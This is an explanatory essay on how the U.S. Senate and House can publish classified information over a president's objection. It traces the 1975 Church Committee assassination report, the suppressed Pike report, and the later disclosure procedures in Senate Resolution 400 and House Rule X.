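# The power of legislators to disclose classified information to the public

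## Who controls government secrets, and what may members of Congress see?

In the United States, the executive branch, meaning the president and the agencies under him, decides which government information is secret. Information is classified when the executive branch marks it secret under a presidential order because its release could harm national security. Congress needs much of this information because it funds the armed forces and the spy agencies, writes the laws that bind them and investigates them when something goes wrong. Some members therefore learn secrets that the public does not. Since the 1970s, the Senate and the House of Representatives have each had rules that allow them to publish such secrets over the president's objection. The usefulness of those rules depends first on which members know enough to invoke them.

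### An executive order, and one large exception

The secrecy system rests on an executive order, a written instruction from the president to the agencies, which a later president can replace without asking Congress. President Barack Obama signed the order now in force, Executive Order 13526, in December 2009, and ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) still treats it as the source of the rules. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, supervises the system from the National Archives.)

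The agency that originates information also chooses how secret it is. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) lists three levels, based on the harm to national security that unauthorized release would cause: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious" damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. These definitions give officials wide discretion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper describes the CIA overruling the State Department after it approved documents for release. She also gives the last official count, which recorded 58,501 original decisions to classify information in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, which applied existing decisions to new material. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has published no government-wide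 count since, because the agencies' data were too poor.

Government officials also complain about excessive secrecy. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the deputy head of the Pentagon wrote on October 5, 2026, that outdated procedures lead to "incorrect classifications", and the Air Force had admitted frequent overclassification in an earlier notice. A secret marking is therefore best read as one official's forecast of harm. It is some evidence that publication would be dangerous, but that evidence gets weaker the more freely officials classify documents.

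Outsiders can ask an agency to review specific information for declassification. If the agency refuses, they can appeal to a panel of senior officials whose rulings only the president can overturn. ISOO put the panel's backlog at more than 1,200 appeals in August 2026, over half of them there because an agency had missed its deadline. Besides being slow, the process requires a citizen to know roughly what to ask for, so it is nearly useless for learning about a program whose existence is secret.

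Nuclear weapons information is the major exception to this. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 treats it as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, even before an official has reviewed it. A president could not end that secrecy by rewriting the executive order, because it comes from an act of Congress. Elsea (2012), in *The Protection of Classified Information*, notes that Congress has legislated on certain other sensitive information, but for most secrets the executive branch makes the rules and applies them.

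### Declassifying, disclosing and leaking

Only the executive branch can declassify information, which means removing its secret marking. Disclosing information means making it public, whether or not it has been declassified. If a congressional committee votes under its rules to publish a classified paragraph and then publishes it, the committee has disclosed the paragraph with the authority of its chamber, but the paragraph remains formally classified.

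A leak is an unauthorized disclosure of classified information, as when an aide passes a classified paragraph to a reporter. Under *Executive Order 13526*, a leak does not automatically declassify the information. This is why officials may decline to discuss a secret that anyone can read online.

Legislators themselves sometimes confuse declassifying information with disclosing it. In August 2014 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (the Senate Intelligence Committee) was unhappy with the passages the executive branch had blacked out of the committee's report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners. Senator Mark Udall reportedly promised to work to "declassify" the findings as fully as possible. Just Security, an online forum on national security law, pointed out that senators cannot declassify anything, but that Udall could press the executive branch to do so or try to have the text published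 while it was still classified.

The mistake matters because different bodies control the two courses. Executive Order 13526 mainly directs executive officials and, according to Just Security, does not purport to restrict legislators. On that view, the committee's own rule stopped its members from publishing the blacked-out passages. The executive branch took the opposite position in 2014, saying that its review had to come before any publication. The constitutional dispute remains unresolved.

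### Who in Congress learns what

Members of Congress do not need a security clearance, which is an official finding, usually made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Winning election makes them eligible, as it does the president and vice president, and federal judges are also exempt. But according to ClearanceJobs' *The 411 on Congressional Security Clearances* (2023), what a member sees depends largely on committee seats, which party leaders control.

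House members, unlike senators, must take an oath before they see anything classified. They swear not to disclose it "except as authorized by the House of Representatives or in accordance with its Rules". This wording gives the House the authority to permit disclosure and does not mention the president.

Staff face more restrictions than members do. They generally need both a clearance and a signed nondisclosure agreement. Each House member may have no more than two cleared aides, neither of whom may have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category that covers much intelligence about sources and methods. Senators may also have two cleared aides, or three if they sit on certain committees such as Armed Services. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, argues that these limits weaken oversight because members rely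 on staff to sift large amounts of material that the staff often cannot see. The argument is strongest for technical programs, where a member without an adviser may not know what to ask.

None of this settles what the executive branch must hand over. Fisher (2001), in *Congressional Access to Executive Branch Information*, observes that the Constitution mentions neither a presidential power to withhold documents from Congress nor a congressional right to have them; both developed through practice. In 1792 the House investigated a military disaster in Ohio in which 657 of 1,400 soldiers died. President Washington's cabinet advised that the House could call for papers and that the president should refuse any "the disclosure of which would injure the public", but it found none that needed to be withheld. Fisher thinks Congress can win most such disputes if it has the will, since it controls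 money and appointments. That is persuasive for documents that Congress knows about, but those powers help less when only a few members know there is anything to dispute, which happens fairly often under the rules on who is told.

A representative who is not on the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence (the House Intelligence Committee) needs the chair's approval to read its files. The chair decides after consulting the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. According to the Congressional Research Service, the answer may be a refusal, a briefing instead of the documents, or partial or full access, and the committee may also decide whether the representative can take notes or bring a cleared aide. The executive branch can ask for tighter limits. A representative who gets access must follow the committee's secrecy rules afterwards. The House Armed Services Committee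 has looser rules, which guarantee access to any House member who asks and has a need to know.

The U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* require the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. The duty also covers illegal activities and serious failures. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that each intelligence agency determines which of its activities are reportable, and that the normal 14-day deadline runs from that determination. The deadline therefore doesn't start unless the agency decides that a matter is significant.

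**The Gang of Eight.** A covert action is an operation to influence conditions abroad in which the United States intends to hide its role. The president must approve each one in a document called a finding and must normally report it to both intelligence committees. A 1980 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, lets the president tell only eight members of Congress when extraordinary circumstances affect vital national interests. The Gang of Eight consists of the two party leaders in each chamber and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. After 180 days, the president must either give the full committees access to the finding or explain why access should stay limited.

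For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, such as a secret method of collecting communications, the executive branch may brief an even smaller group, the four committee leaders known as the "Gang of Four". This practice rests on custom rather than statute. The Bush administration first told Congress of its warrantless surveillance program in this way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*. Critics of both arrangements, including Representative Jane Harman in 2006, objected that the leaders who receive such briefings cannot properly consult colleagues or staff, which leaves them almost nobody to help judge whether their alarm is justified.

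**Special access programs.** A special access program is a classified program with tighter limits on who may know of it than its secrecy level alone would impose. Most of the relevant law concerns the Pentagon. The U.S. Code's *Special access programs* requires the secretary of defense to report on them by March 1 each year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. No program may start until 30 days after those committees have been notified. The secretary may leave information out of the reports if he determines that including it would harm national security, but he must then give that information, with his justification, to the chair and ranking minority member of each committee. The other members may vote on the budget that contains the program without having seen that information.

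Agencies outside the Pentagon have similar duties. The rules are much the same for the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, except that its head may waive even the waiting period. Other departments must send annual reports under the U.S. Code's *Reports relating to certain special access programs and similar programs*. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* covers the rest. Its definition includes "any similar sensitive program established anywhere in the Federal Government", even one that the president has ordered personally. By law, then, placing a program in an unusual office does not exempt it from congressional oversight, but that oversight depends on officials reporting the program, and members have no independent list to check the reports against.

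### What the Constitution and the statutes ask of Congress

The Constitution addresses congressional secrecy in one passage. Article I, section 5, lets each house make its own rules and requires each to keep a journal of its proceedings and publish it from time to time, "excepting such Parts as may in their Judgment require Secrecy". Both sides in the later disputes can find support in this passage, because it leaves the judgment about secrecy to each house but concerns the record of the house's own proceedings, not CIA documents that the executive branch has lent to a committee.

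The same article is the basis for closed sessions, sittings of a whole chamber that exclude the public and the press. The Senate met only in secret until 1794. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*, the Senate had held 57 closed sessions since 1929 and the House four since 1830, as of the end of 2014. One senator can force a closed session if a second supports the motion. What members say there stays secret unless the chamber votes to release it, so a few senators can use a closed session to warn the rest of the Senate without informing the public.

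Congress has also required itself by statute to protect classified information. Section 3091(d) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires each house to establish, by its own rule or resolution, "procedures to protect from unauthorized disclosure all classified information" that reaches the intelligence committees or members under the intelligence oversight laws. The houses must consult the director of national intelligence, the president's chief intelligence official, on those procedures, but they do not need the director's consent. Because the statute is aimed at *unauthorized* disclosure and leaves the procedures to each house, it is consistent with a procedure by which a house authorizes publication itself. The same subsection requires the intelligence committees to alert their chamber promptly to any intelligence matter that requires its attention, but does not require them to alert the public.

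Each house has written such a procedure. The Senate's is Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the 1976 resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee, and the House's is Rule X, clause 11(g). Both give the power to publish to a committee and, if the president objects, to the full chamber, but not to a member acting alone. Section 8 also forbids members of the Senate committee to disclose information that requires a committee vote before that vote takes place. A member who discloses information alone must rely on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause for protection from prosecution, and may still face punishment by colleagues.

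The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) opens with the statement that democratic principles "require that the American people be informed of the activities of their Government". Yet a representative may learn in a restricted briefing of a program that she believes could do great harm, such as a weapon, a surveillance system or an attempt to build a powerful artificial intelligence. She can question the officials who run it, and she can vote against its funding, though perhaps without telling her colleagues why. Her constituents cannot press her to act or judge whether she acted well, because they do not know about the program.

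## What happened when a Senate committee published the CIA assassination report in 1975?

In November 1975 a temporary committee of eleven senators published a report on secret CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. President Gerald Ford had asked them not to, and no Senate rule clearly settled whether they could. The committee was formally the Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities, but most people called it the Church Committee, after its chairman, the Idaho Democrat Frank Church. The episode contributed a good deal to the creation six months later of the permanent Senate Intelligence Committee, which had written rules on disclosure.

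### A bargain over access

The inquiry began after the New York Times reported on December 22, 1974, that the CIA had spied on American citizens on a large scale, although the law barred it from domestic work. According to *White House Efforts to Blunt 1975 Church Committee Investigation into CIA Abuses* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2015), President Ford first tried to keep the investigation inside the executive branch, then told visiting newspaper editors that he wanted it to avoid matters such as assassination plots. The remark made assassination a public issue. The Senate created the committee on January 27, 1975, passing Senate Resolution 21 by 82 votes to 4 (U.S. Senate Historical Office, *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*). Party leaders chose six Democrats and five Republicans with a range of views.

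The committee took months to get the documents. White House staff reviewed its requests, and Richard Cheney, then a deputy assistant to the president, decided which to grant. Investigators could read some files only at the agency that held them, and they got briefings instead of documents for material bearing on the president. Eventually the CIA agreed to open Top Secret files if it could review the committee's draft before publication, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a nongovernmental research group that collects declassified records.

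This bargain let the CIA contest any passage but not veto it. The CIA's top lawyer, John Warner, advised that year that he could see no plain authority for Congress to release classified information, but he had no doubt that the Constitution protected Congress from the consequences if it did. That advice may explain why the administration relied on persuasion for the rest of the dispute and why a private individual filed the only lawsuit.

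### "That no report be published"

After his staff read the draft, CIA Director William Colby wrote to Ford that any exposure of these events "could only do grievous damage to our country". He urged the president to talk Church out of publishing. William Hyland, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, wanted to withhold only portions of the report.

A White House aide, Jack Marsh, then gave Ford a paper that let him choose whether to cooperate with publication, try to restrict what came out and who received it, or oppose publishing the report in its present form. Ford checked the option "that no report be published". Marsh passed on the reasoning of Colby, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and others, which was mostly about the country's reputation. They expected an official admission of assassination plotting to have a "shattering impact" abroad, humiliate the country and give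 its adversaries leverage.

Ford (1975), in his October 31 *Letter to the Chairman and Members of the Senate Select Committee*, urged the committee not to publish the report. He called assassination abhorrent and pointed out that the allegations concerned earlier administrations of both parties. He predicted "grievous damage" from publication, which hostile governments would exploit, and warned that foreign agents who studied the report could identify and endanger individuals. He also argued that the committee could do its job without publishing, since Congress could pass laws and the Justice Department could bring prosecutions using the secret material.

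President Ford's most durable argument was that he had given the committee the documents in classified form, and that sharing sensitive information with a committee was different from letting it publish that information. A president who expects a committee to publish what it receives has a reason to withhold it. This argument applies to any secret, however embarrassing or harmless it turns out to be, and it came up again when the full Senate met.

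Church replied on November 4 that the national interest was better served by telling Americans "the true and complete story", so that they could correct their government's mistakes. The committee had decided during the summer to publish. After Ford's letter, it voted again to publish, with no dissent and one abstention.

Church later told his colleagues that the committee published the report because voters could judge its recommendations only if they knew the facts, and because press leaks had already revealed part of the story in a way that was unfair to some of the people involved. He also said that everyone, including the president, had understood from the start that the inquiry would end in a public report. If so, Ford was trying to change the terms late. In his letter, however, Ford mentioned no such understanding and recalled only his public statement in June that members would handle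 the material with "utmost prudence".

### Which names to print

The committee took the danger to individuals seriously. A longtime CIA employee spent several days with its staff, marking places where publishing a name might endanger someone's life or livelihood. For each one, the committee decided whether to delete the name, replace it with an alias or leave it in. The vice chairman, Texas Republican John Tower, said the committee had also cut every reference that might have revealed a sensitive source or method.

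The Congressional Record's *Proceedings in Closed Session* (1975) reports that Church told the Senate the committee had removed 20 of the names that the executive branch wanted out and had kept about nine, though he then listed ten. Those kept included three senior CIA officials who had helped to plan the plots and appeared throughout the story. They also included the ranking American official in the Dominican Republic, who had been in close touch with the men who killed its dictator and had since identified himself in a letter to the Washington Post. The others were two Chileans whom military courts had convicted, two Mafia figures, and the CIA's go-between with the Mafia, who had already held a press conference about it.

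The committee mostly kept names in the report that were already public or belonged to people responsible for the events. Colby still made a last-minute appeal to remove about a dozen names, including those of some people he thought were at risk of violence. The committee had the stronger argument for naming people who had identified themselves. For the others, readers had to trust the committee's judgment of a risk that the CIA was better placed to assess.

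One former official went to court to keep his name out of the report. Federal district judge Gerhard Gesell heard the CIA's lawyers in private, then heard arguments in open court. According to Church's account, the judge concluded that privacy was the only right conceivably at stake, and that a former official has no right to privacy against Congress "where his official conduct is under review". He also called the committee's standards for naming people "responsible criteria".

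The ruling helped the committee, but it was narrow. The plaintiff was defending his own privacy. Nobody asked the judge whether a committee may disclose classified information when the president objects, and no court decided that question in 1975.

### The closed session of November 20

At 9 a.m. on November 20, the Senate went into a closed session due to end by 1 p.m. Printed copies of the report were on the senators' desks. According to the cover, the press could use the contents from 4 p.m. that day. Church said the committee was holding back the press copies until it had spoken to the Senate.

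Ford repeated his objection the same day in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Concerning the Report of the Senate Select Committee*, writing that he hoped the Senate would "not authorize this publication". His wording assumed that publication needed the Senate's authorization, but the committee denied that it did.

Committee members presented their findings in the first part of the session. Even some who had signed the report disliked releasing it. Tower said that he respected his colleagues' decision but still doubted that it was wise. Barry Goldwater, an Arizona Republican, said that he had signed only out of gratitude for the work done, and that the Senate would regret the release. He thought the report would make foreign governments less willing to share secrets with the United States. Walter Huddleston, a Kentucky Democrat, answered that the committee had made "massive deletions" after long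 talks with the agencies and had distinguished embarrassment from real harm to security.

Robert Griffin of Michigan, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, then raised a different objection. He wanted to know who had the power to decide whether to publish the report, and said he was not there to argue about whether publishing it was wise.

Griffin read Senate Rule XXXVI, as it then stood, as requiring a vote of the whole Senate before the committee could publish. Section 3 required senators to keep secret all confidential communications from the president to the Senate. Section 5 barred anyone from disclosing, "without leave of the Senate", documents that the president or a department head had sent at the request of the Senate "or any committee thereof", if the related proceedings were secret. The CIA papers had come from the executive branch in classified form, at a committee's request,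 for a secret inquiry. Under Section 4, a senator who disclosed the Senate's secret business could be expelled.

Griffin rejected the idea that the Senate could let the report go out unless someone moved to stop it. He argued that this would let any committee or subcommittee publish secrets the executive branch had given it, and that presidents would then stop trusting Congress with them. He pointed to the Foreign Relations Committee, which had recently voted to release classified documents on an agreement over the Sinai after the New York Times had already printed them, and had later acknowledged that it had broken the Senate's rules. He wanted to postpone the decision until after the coming recess because senators had not had time to read the report.

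Church disagreed completely. He said Senate Resolution 21 had delegated to the committee the authority to issue any reports it judged warranted. The Senate could still stop this one, but it would have to pass a motion against its own committee. He said the Senate's parliamentarian, its adviser on procedure, had given an opinion that supported the committee.

Walter Mondale, a Minnesota Democrat on the committee, argued that Rule XXXVI covered private communications to the Senate as a whole, such as papers on a treaty, but not the material that committees receive routinely, which is often classified and which they often release. He said the committee had asked for the session out of deference to its colleagues, so that they could hear the report first and ask questions that nobody could answer in public. He added that the committee was not seeking their approval.

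John Pastore of Rhode Island was not persuaded, and his doubts carried some weight because he had introduced Resolution 21. He had told Griffin that he agreed with him, and he now asked why the Senate was meeting in secret if the committee was not seeking its approval.

The text of the rule partly supported each side. The words "any committee thereof" count against Mondale because they show that Section 5 covered documents requested by a committee. In his favor, the same section concerned papers "communicated to the Senate", and Resolution 21 was a later, more specific instruction. The committee also had a practical advantage under either reading. Church admitted that, with copies on a hundred desks, it would be hard to keep the contents from spreading after the session.

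Horrock (1975), in *Senate Panel, Reporting on C.I.A., Asserts U.S. Aides Were Involved in Plots*, reported in the next day's New York Times that the Senate "refused to vote" after four hours of closed debate, which left the decision to the committee. The committee released the report that afternoon over Ford's objection. Griffin had said the rules did not allow the Senate to leave publication to its committee.

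### What the public learned, and what followed

In its 347-page report, the committee found that American officials had started plots to kill Fidel Castro of Cuba and Patrice Lumumba of the Congo. The CIA had used Mafia figures against Castro and sent poison to the Congo for use against Lumumba. The committee also found that American officials had encouraged, or known about, coup plots that led to the deaths of Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam and General René Schneider in Chile. It found no evidence that a plot begun by American officials had killed a foreign leader, and it could not establish whether any president had ordered one.

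On February 18, 1976, Ford signed Executive Order 11905, which forbade government employees to engage in political assassination. The committee had wanted a criminal statute, which a later president could not have revoked alone. Even so, the White House changed its official policy within three months of the report's publication, which it had tried to prevent.

It is harder to establish whether the predicted damage occurred. In December 1975 an assassin killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, and the public turned against the inquiry. Neither the U.S. Senate Historical Office nor the short history *Church Committee Created* traces his death to anything the committee had published. Neither account mentions the harm Goldwater feared, that allies would share less, but this proves little because such harm might leave no public record.

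### How far the precedent reaches

The events in the report were over. The Castro plots had ended by 1965, and Schneider had died in 1970. Newspapers had also been printing outlines of the plots for seven months before the release. Publication therefore exposed past misconduct with little risk to current operations, and Huddleston said the committee had made its deletions partly to protect ongoing intelligence work. A legislator who wants to stop a current program would face a stronger claim of harm than Ford could make, but she would also have a stronger reason to speak, because the public could still act to stop it.

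The committee was also unanimous in adopting the report, although Philip Hart of Michigan, who had missed many hearings through illness, did not sign it. That unanimity mattered on November 20, when Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, told the Senate early in the session that he would support whatever the committee thought best. Tower and Goldwater did not support the committee's final report in 1976. Had they opposed the assassination report as well, Griffin might have found the votes to delay it.

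Much of what the committee learned also stayed secret. The day after Church wrote to Ford, he and Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican, had dinner with Colby to look for a compromise on the committee's studies of other covert actions. A second set of documents from the National Security Archive (2025) includes a CIA lawyer's November 7 memo on the terms under discussion. The committee would work with the CIA to delete names and would hold a public hearing or issue a public report on only one more covert action, the American effort to keep Salvador Allende from power in Chile.

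Ford opposed even the Chile hearing, although his attorney general had warned that critics could call such a decision a cover-up. The committee held the hearing on December 4 and published a 62-page study the same day. Its staff had first reviewed the text line by line with CIA officials at CIA headquarters. Gregory Treverton, who helped write the study, later recalled that they had seemed to be establishing that CIA papers were "government documents, not just the Executive Branch's". Four other studies, on the Congo, Indonesia, Laos and a country whose name the censors still black out, remain secret fifty years later.

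A committee can also publish only what it has. The Senate committee won the argument over publication, but it never got full access to the evidence. On Chile, the White House withheld notes of a crucial National Security Council meeting, Kissinger concealed the transcripts of his telephone calls, and the CIA withheld records of $35,000 in payments that helped Schneider's killers flee.

### The House suppressed its report

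The House of Representatives ran its own inquiry in 1975, led by the New York Democrat Otis Pike, and it went much worse than the Senate's. The fullest short account is *From Otis Pike to Devin Nunes*, on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. When agencies refused to supply documents, the Pike Committee issued subpoenas, or legally binding demands for evidence. In September the Justice Department cut off all cooperation, saying the committee intended to reveal secrets. Kissinger wanted to fight the subpoenas all the way to the Supreme Court.

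Government lawyers thought Ford would lose, so they advised him to hand over the information and later ask Congress to suppress whatever the investigators wrote. Ford agreed. The agencies described the documents as "loaned" to the committee, and the committee tacitly promised to release nothing without the executive branch's approval. When the report was finished, Ford asked the House to withhold it, and in January 1976 the House voted to do so.

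Someone leaked the Pike Committee's report anyway to Daniel Schorr, a television reporter, who passed it on. On February 16, 1976, the Village Voice, a New York weekly, printed a summary with a headline advertising it as something President Ford wanted to keep from readers, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *House Suppresses Pike Committee Report on CIA Abuses*. The House investigated the leak but has never officially released the report.

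Two differences between the cases probably explain most of the difference in results. First, the Church Committee had promised the CIA a chance to review its draft, whereas the Pike Committee had accepted documents on terms that let the executive branch object to any release. Second, senators who disliked the assassination report needed a majority to stop it and did not get a vote, while the House did vote and sided with the president.

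Suppression did not keep the information secret either. The public read it in a newspaper's version, which the House had not authorized and could not correct without confirming what was true.

### The rules written afterwards

Within months of Griffin's challenge, the Senate was debating how to put the rules for disclosure in writing. *To Create a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Raiford, 1976) traces the drafts of Senate Resolution 400. Church's bill for a permanent committee would have let the full Senate approve disclosure over the president's objection. The Government Operations Committee put a similar power into Resolution 400 and approved the resolution 12 to 0 on February 24, 1976.

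The Senate Rules Committee then voted 5 to 4 to send the Senate a substitute that removed the disclosure power, the new committee's authority over legislation, and its right to be "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Senate leaders negotiated a replacement, known as the Cannon Compromise, that restored all three. The Senate adopted it on May 19 by 72 votes to 22. The disclosure power is now Section 8.

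Section 8 drew on the positions of both sides in the closed session. Church and Mondale got written recognition that a committee can start the process of disclosing classified information against a president's wishes. Griffin got the rule he had asked for, which sends the matter to the whole Senate once the president objects. The Senate could no longer avoid the question and let a report appear, as it had in November 1975.

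The House adopted a similar rule even though its own Pike Committee had lost the vote on its report. Having seen the Church Committee succeed, the Pike Committee recommended that any permanent intelligence committee have a recognized right to release information, and it drafted the wording. *Unredacted* reports that the House adopted this wording unchanged when it set up its permanent committee in 1977, and the rule survives as Rule X, clause 11(g). It leaves the final decision with the full House, which had shown in the vote on the Pike report that it might side with the president.

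## How can a congressional committee publish secrets over the president's objection?

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400 and clause 11(g) of House Rule X both leave the final decision to the full chamber if the president objects. But the earlier steps are easy to stall, and as far as the record shows, neither chamber has ever taken the final vote.

### From one senator's request to the president's reply

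The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Rules of Procedure* (2017) reprint Section 8 as the Senate has amended it since 1976. If even one member requests a vote on disclosing information, the committee must meet and vote within five days.

Section 8 provides no remedy if the chair fails to call the meeting. Under the committee's ordinary rules, five members can ask the chair in writing for a meeting and call it themselves if he has not done so within seven days. A senator therefore needs four allies to force a meeting, which can take a little over a week, and otherwise depends on the chair to follow the rule.

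At the meeting, the committee decides whether "the public interest would be served by such disclosure". Section 8 does not define the public interest or require the committee to find that publication would be harmless, so members can weigh harm against benefit as they see fit. A majority of those present and voting is enough. Resolution 400 gives the majority party only one more seat than the minority, so a united minority needs one senator from the majority to win the vote.

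The president has a role only if the executive branch classified the information, submitted it to the committee and asked the committee to keep it secret. Otherwise, the committee can publish after its own vote. When Congress writes a report itself, there is room for argument about whether the executive branch submitted the information in it. Senator Bob Graham, a Florida Democrat who had chaired the committee, later said of a congressional report on the September 11 attacks that Congress had developed the material and the executive branch had not supplied it. That argument is fair for the report's conclusions but much weaker for any passage that repeats facts from an agency's files.

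When all three conditions are met, the committee must notify the Senate's majority and minority leaders of its vote and consult them before it notifies the president. Point of Order's blog post *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* says that the Senate added this step in 2004, and presumes that the aim was to give the leaders a chance to settle the dispute before the president received formal notice. The leaders cannot veto the disclosure, but they may be able to delay it because Section 8 sets no time limit on the consultation.

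The president then has five days to respond. To stop publication, he must personally write to the committee, give his reasons and certify that the threat to the national interest "is of such gravity that it outweighs any public interest in the disclosure". If he misses the deadline, the committee may publish.

### When the president objects

If the president objects in writing, the committee may refer the matter to the Senate by a second majority vote, or the two party leaders may refer it jointly. Nobody has to refer it, and there is no deadline. Without a referral, the information apparently stays secret, because the committee can publish on its own authority only if the president does not object.

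If the committee votes to refer the matter to the Senate, its chair must report it by the Senate's next sitting day. The Senate goes into closed session to consider the disclosure one hour after it convenes on the fourth sitting day after that report, unless the majority and minority leaders agree on an earlier time.

Senators may debate until the end of the ninth sitting day after the report. They must then vote immediately, in open session, without revealing the information. The time limit seems to rule out a filibuster, in which a minority of senators prolongs debate to prevent a vote.

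The Senate has three options, and it can apply different ones to different parts of the material:

- It can approve disclosure, in which case the committee must publish.
- It can disapprove disclosure, in which case the committee must not publish.
- It can send the matter back to the committee, which then makes the final decision.

Sending the matter back to the committee would let senators avoid responsibility for the result. It would also favor publication, since the committee has already voted for it once. If the Senate approves disclosure, a senator still has the right to move to reconsider the vote, which could briefly delay publication.

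In 1976 the Senate considered a stricter arrangement, the substitute resolution in the Senate Committee on Rules and Administration's *Proposed Standing Committee on Intelligence Activities* (1976), which would have taken the decision away from the intelligence committee. If a report contained information that the executive branch wanted kept secret, and the committee thought publishing it might harm national security, the full Senate would have decided in closed session, even if the president had said nothing. Griffin sat on the Rules Committee, and the proposal matched his view of who should decide.

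Section 8 instead involves the Senate only after the president objects. Point of Order quotes the Government Operations Committee's prediction that formal disagreements would occur "only rarely", since the committee and the executive branch should normally be able to work out their differences. Church thought some conflicts would be unavoidable and wanted the full Senate to decide the important ones.

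### How long the process takes

Suppose a member of the committee requests a vote on Monday, March 1, 2027, and the Senate sits every weekday except during a recess from March 29 to April 9. In both columns below, the president waits until his last day to object, as a president who wants to delay publication probably would.

| Step | Fast course | Slow course |
|---|---|---|
| Member requests a vote | Monday, March 1 | Monday, March 1 |
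| Committee votes to disclose | Monday, March 1 | Saturday, March 6 (last day allowed) |
| Committee consults the leaders, then notifies the president | Monday, March 1 | Monday, March 22 (**no deadline**) |
| President objects | Saturday, March 6 | Saturday, March 27 |
| Committee refers the matter to the Senate | Saturday, March 6 | Monday, April 12 (**no deadline**) |
| Chair reports it to the Senate | Monday, March 8 | Tuesday, April 13 |
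| Closed session begins | Monday, March 8, if both leaders agree | Monday, April 19 |
| Senate votes in public | Monday, March 8 | Monday, April 26 (last day allowed) |

The fast course takes one week and the slow one takes eight weeks. Unless the leaders agreed to speed up the fast course, the closed session would begin on Friday, March 12, and the Senate would have to vote by Friday, March 19. If the president did not object, the committee could publish on Sunday, March 7.

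The slow course could take much longer than eight weeks. That estimate includes a guess of about a month for consulting the leaders and referring the matter, since neither step has a deadline. The time limits on the committee and the president seem to count calendar days, but the later limits count only days when the Senate sits, so a long recess after the referral would pause them. A senator who wants to warn the public about something urgent needs cooperative leaders as well as a majority on the committee.

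### The House version

The House rule has the same first steps but gives its party leaders no formal role.

| Stage | Senate: Section 8 | House: Rule X, clause 11(g) |
|---|---|---|
| First vote | Within five days of any committee member's request | Same |
| Standard | Disclosure would serve the public interest | Same |
| Notice | Party leaders first, then the president | President only |
| President's objection | Within five days, personal and written, with reasons and a certification | Same |
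| Who may refer it | A committee majority, or both party leaders jointly | A committee majority, with a recommendation |
| If nobody refers it | Not stated, but the objection apparently stands | The committee may not publish without the House's permission |
| Start of closed session | Automatic on the fourth sitting day after the report, or earlier if the leaders agree | The House must pass a motion; if the chair offers none within four sitting days, any member may |
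| Debate | Until the ninth sitting day at the latest | Two hours |
| Final vote | In public: approve, disapprove or return to the committee | In public: approve the committee's recommendation or return the matter to the committee |

The two chambers differ most after the referral. The Senate goes into closed session automatically, while the House can refuse to and so never decide whether to disclose the information. But if the House agrees to a closed session, it can finish within hours.

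According to a note in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Rules of the House of Representatives*, the restrictions in clause 11(g) on releasing classified information apply only to the committee and do not stop the House from releasing any matter that a member properly puts before it in closed session. The note cites a precedent of February 25, 1980, when the House met in secret to discuss Cuban and other communist involvement in Nicaragua.

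A representative who has confidential information can move for a closed session without going through the Intelligence Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House votes on the motion without debate and a simple majority decides, but that majority can be hard to get. The House defeated an attempt to hold a closed session on Iraq war intelligence in September 2006 and rejected three more attempts on a single day in May 2007, during debate on an intelligence bill. Even after a closed session, the House would still have to vote to release what the member had told it.

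Under the House intelligence committee's *Rules of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* for the 2025–2026 Congress, any member can ask the committee to bring a matter to the attention of the House. The committee must meet "at the earliest practicable opportunity" to consider the request. If it agrees, it must consider whether to seek an immediate closed session or to disclose the matter publicly under clause 11(g). A worried member can therefore use one meeting to ask for a warning to her colleagues and a warning to the public.

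### What the rules leave out

Both rules cover only information that an intelligence committee holds. The Pentagon's annual reports on special access programs go to the armed services and appropriations committees, and neither rule gives those committees the power to publish. A senator on the Armed Services Committee who wanted to disclose something in those reports would be subject to the Senate's general secrecy rules, over which Griffin and Church disagreed. If the Intelligence Committee had the same information, she could ask one of its members to request a vote.

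Committee rule 9.7 forbids members of the Senate Intelligence Committee and their staff to reveal classified material "in whole or in part or by way of summary" unless the Section 8 process ends in disclosure. Paraphrasing the material would also break the rule. But members and staff do not need permission to discuss it, as part of their routine oversight duties, with other senators who need the information for official work. A worried member can therefore look for allies outside the committee before forcing a vote.

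Those allies have fewer options. A senator who is not on the committee cannot request a vote under Section 8. When the committee shows her classified material, it must keep a written record of what she received and remind her of her duty to protect it. Under Section 8, she may then disclose the material only in a closed session of the Senate.

That restriction may have a gap. It covers information about *lawful* intelligence activities that the committee has decided should stay secret. Read literally, it doesn't apply to information about an illegal program, or to information on which the committee has never voted. Relying on this reading would be risky for a senator, because Section 8 does not specify who decides whether a program is lawful, and the committee tells every recipient in its notice to protect the material regardless.

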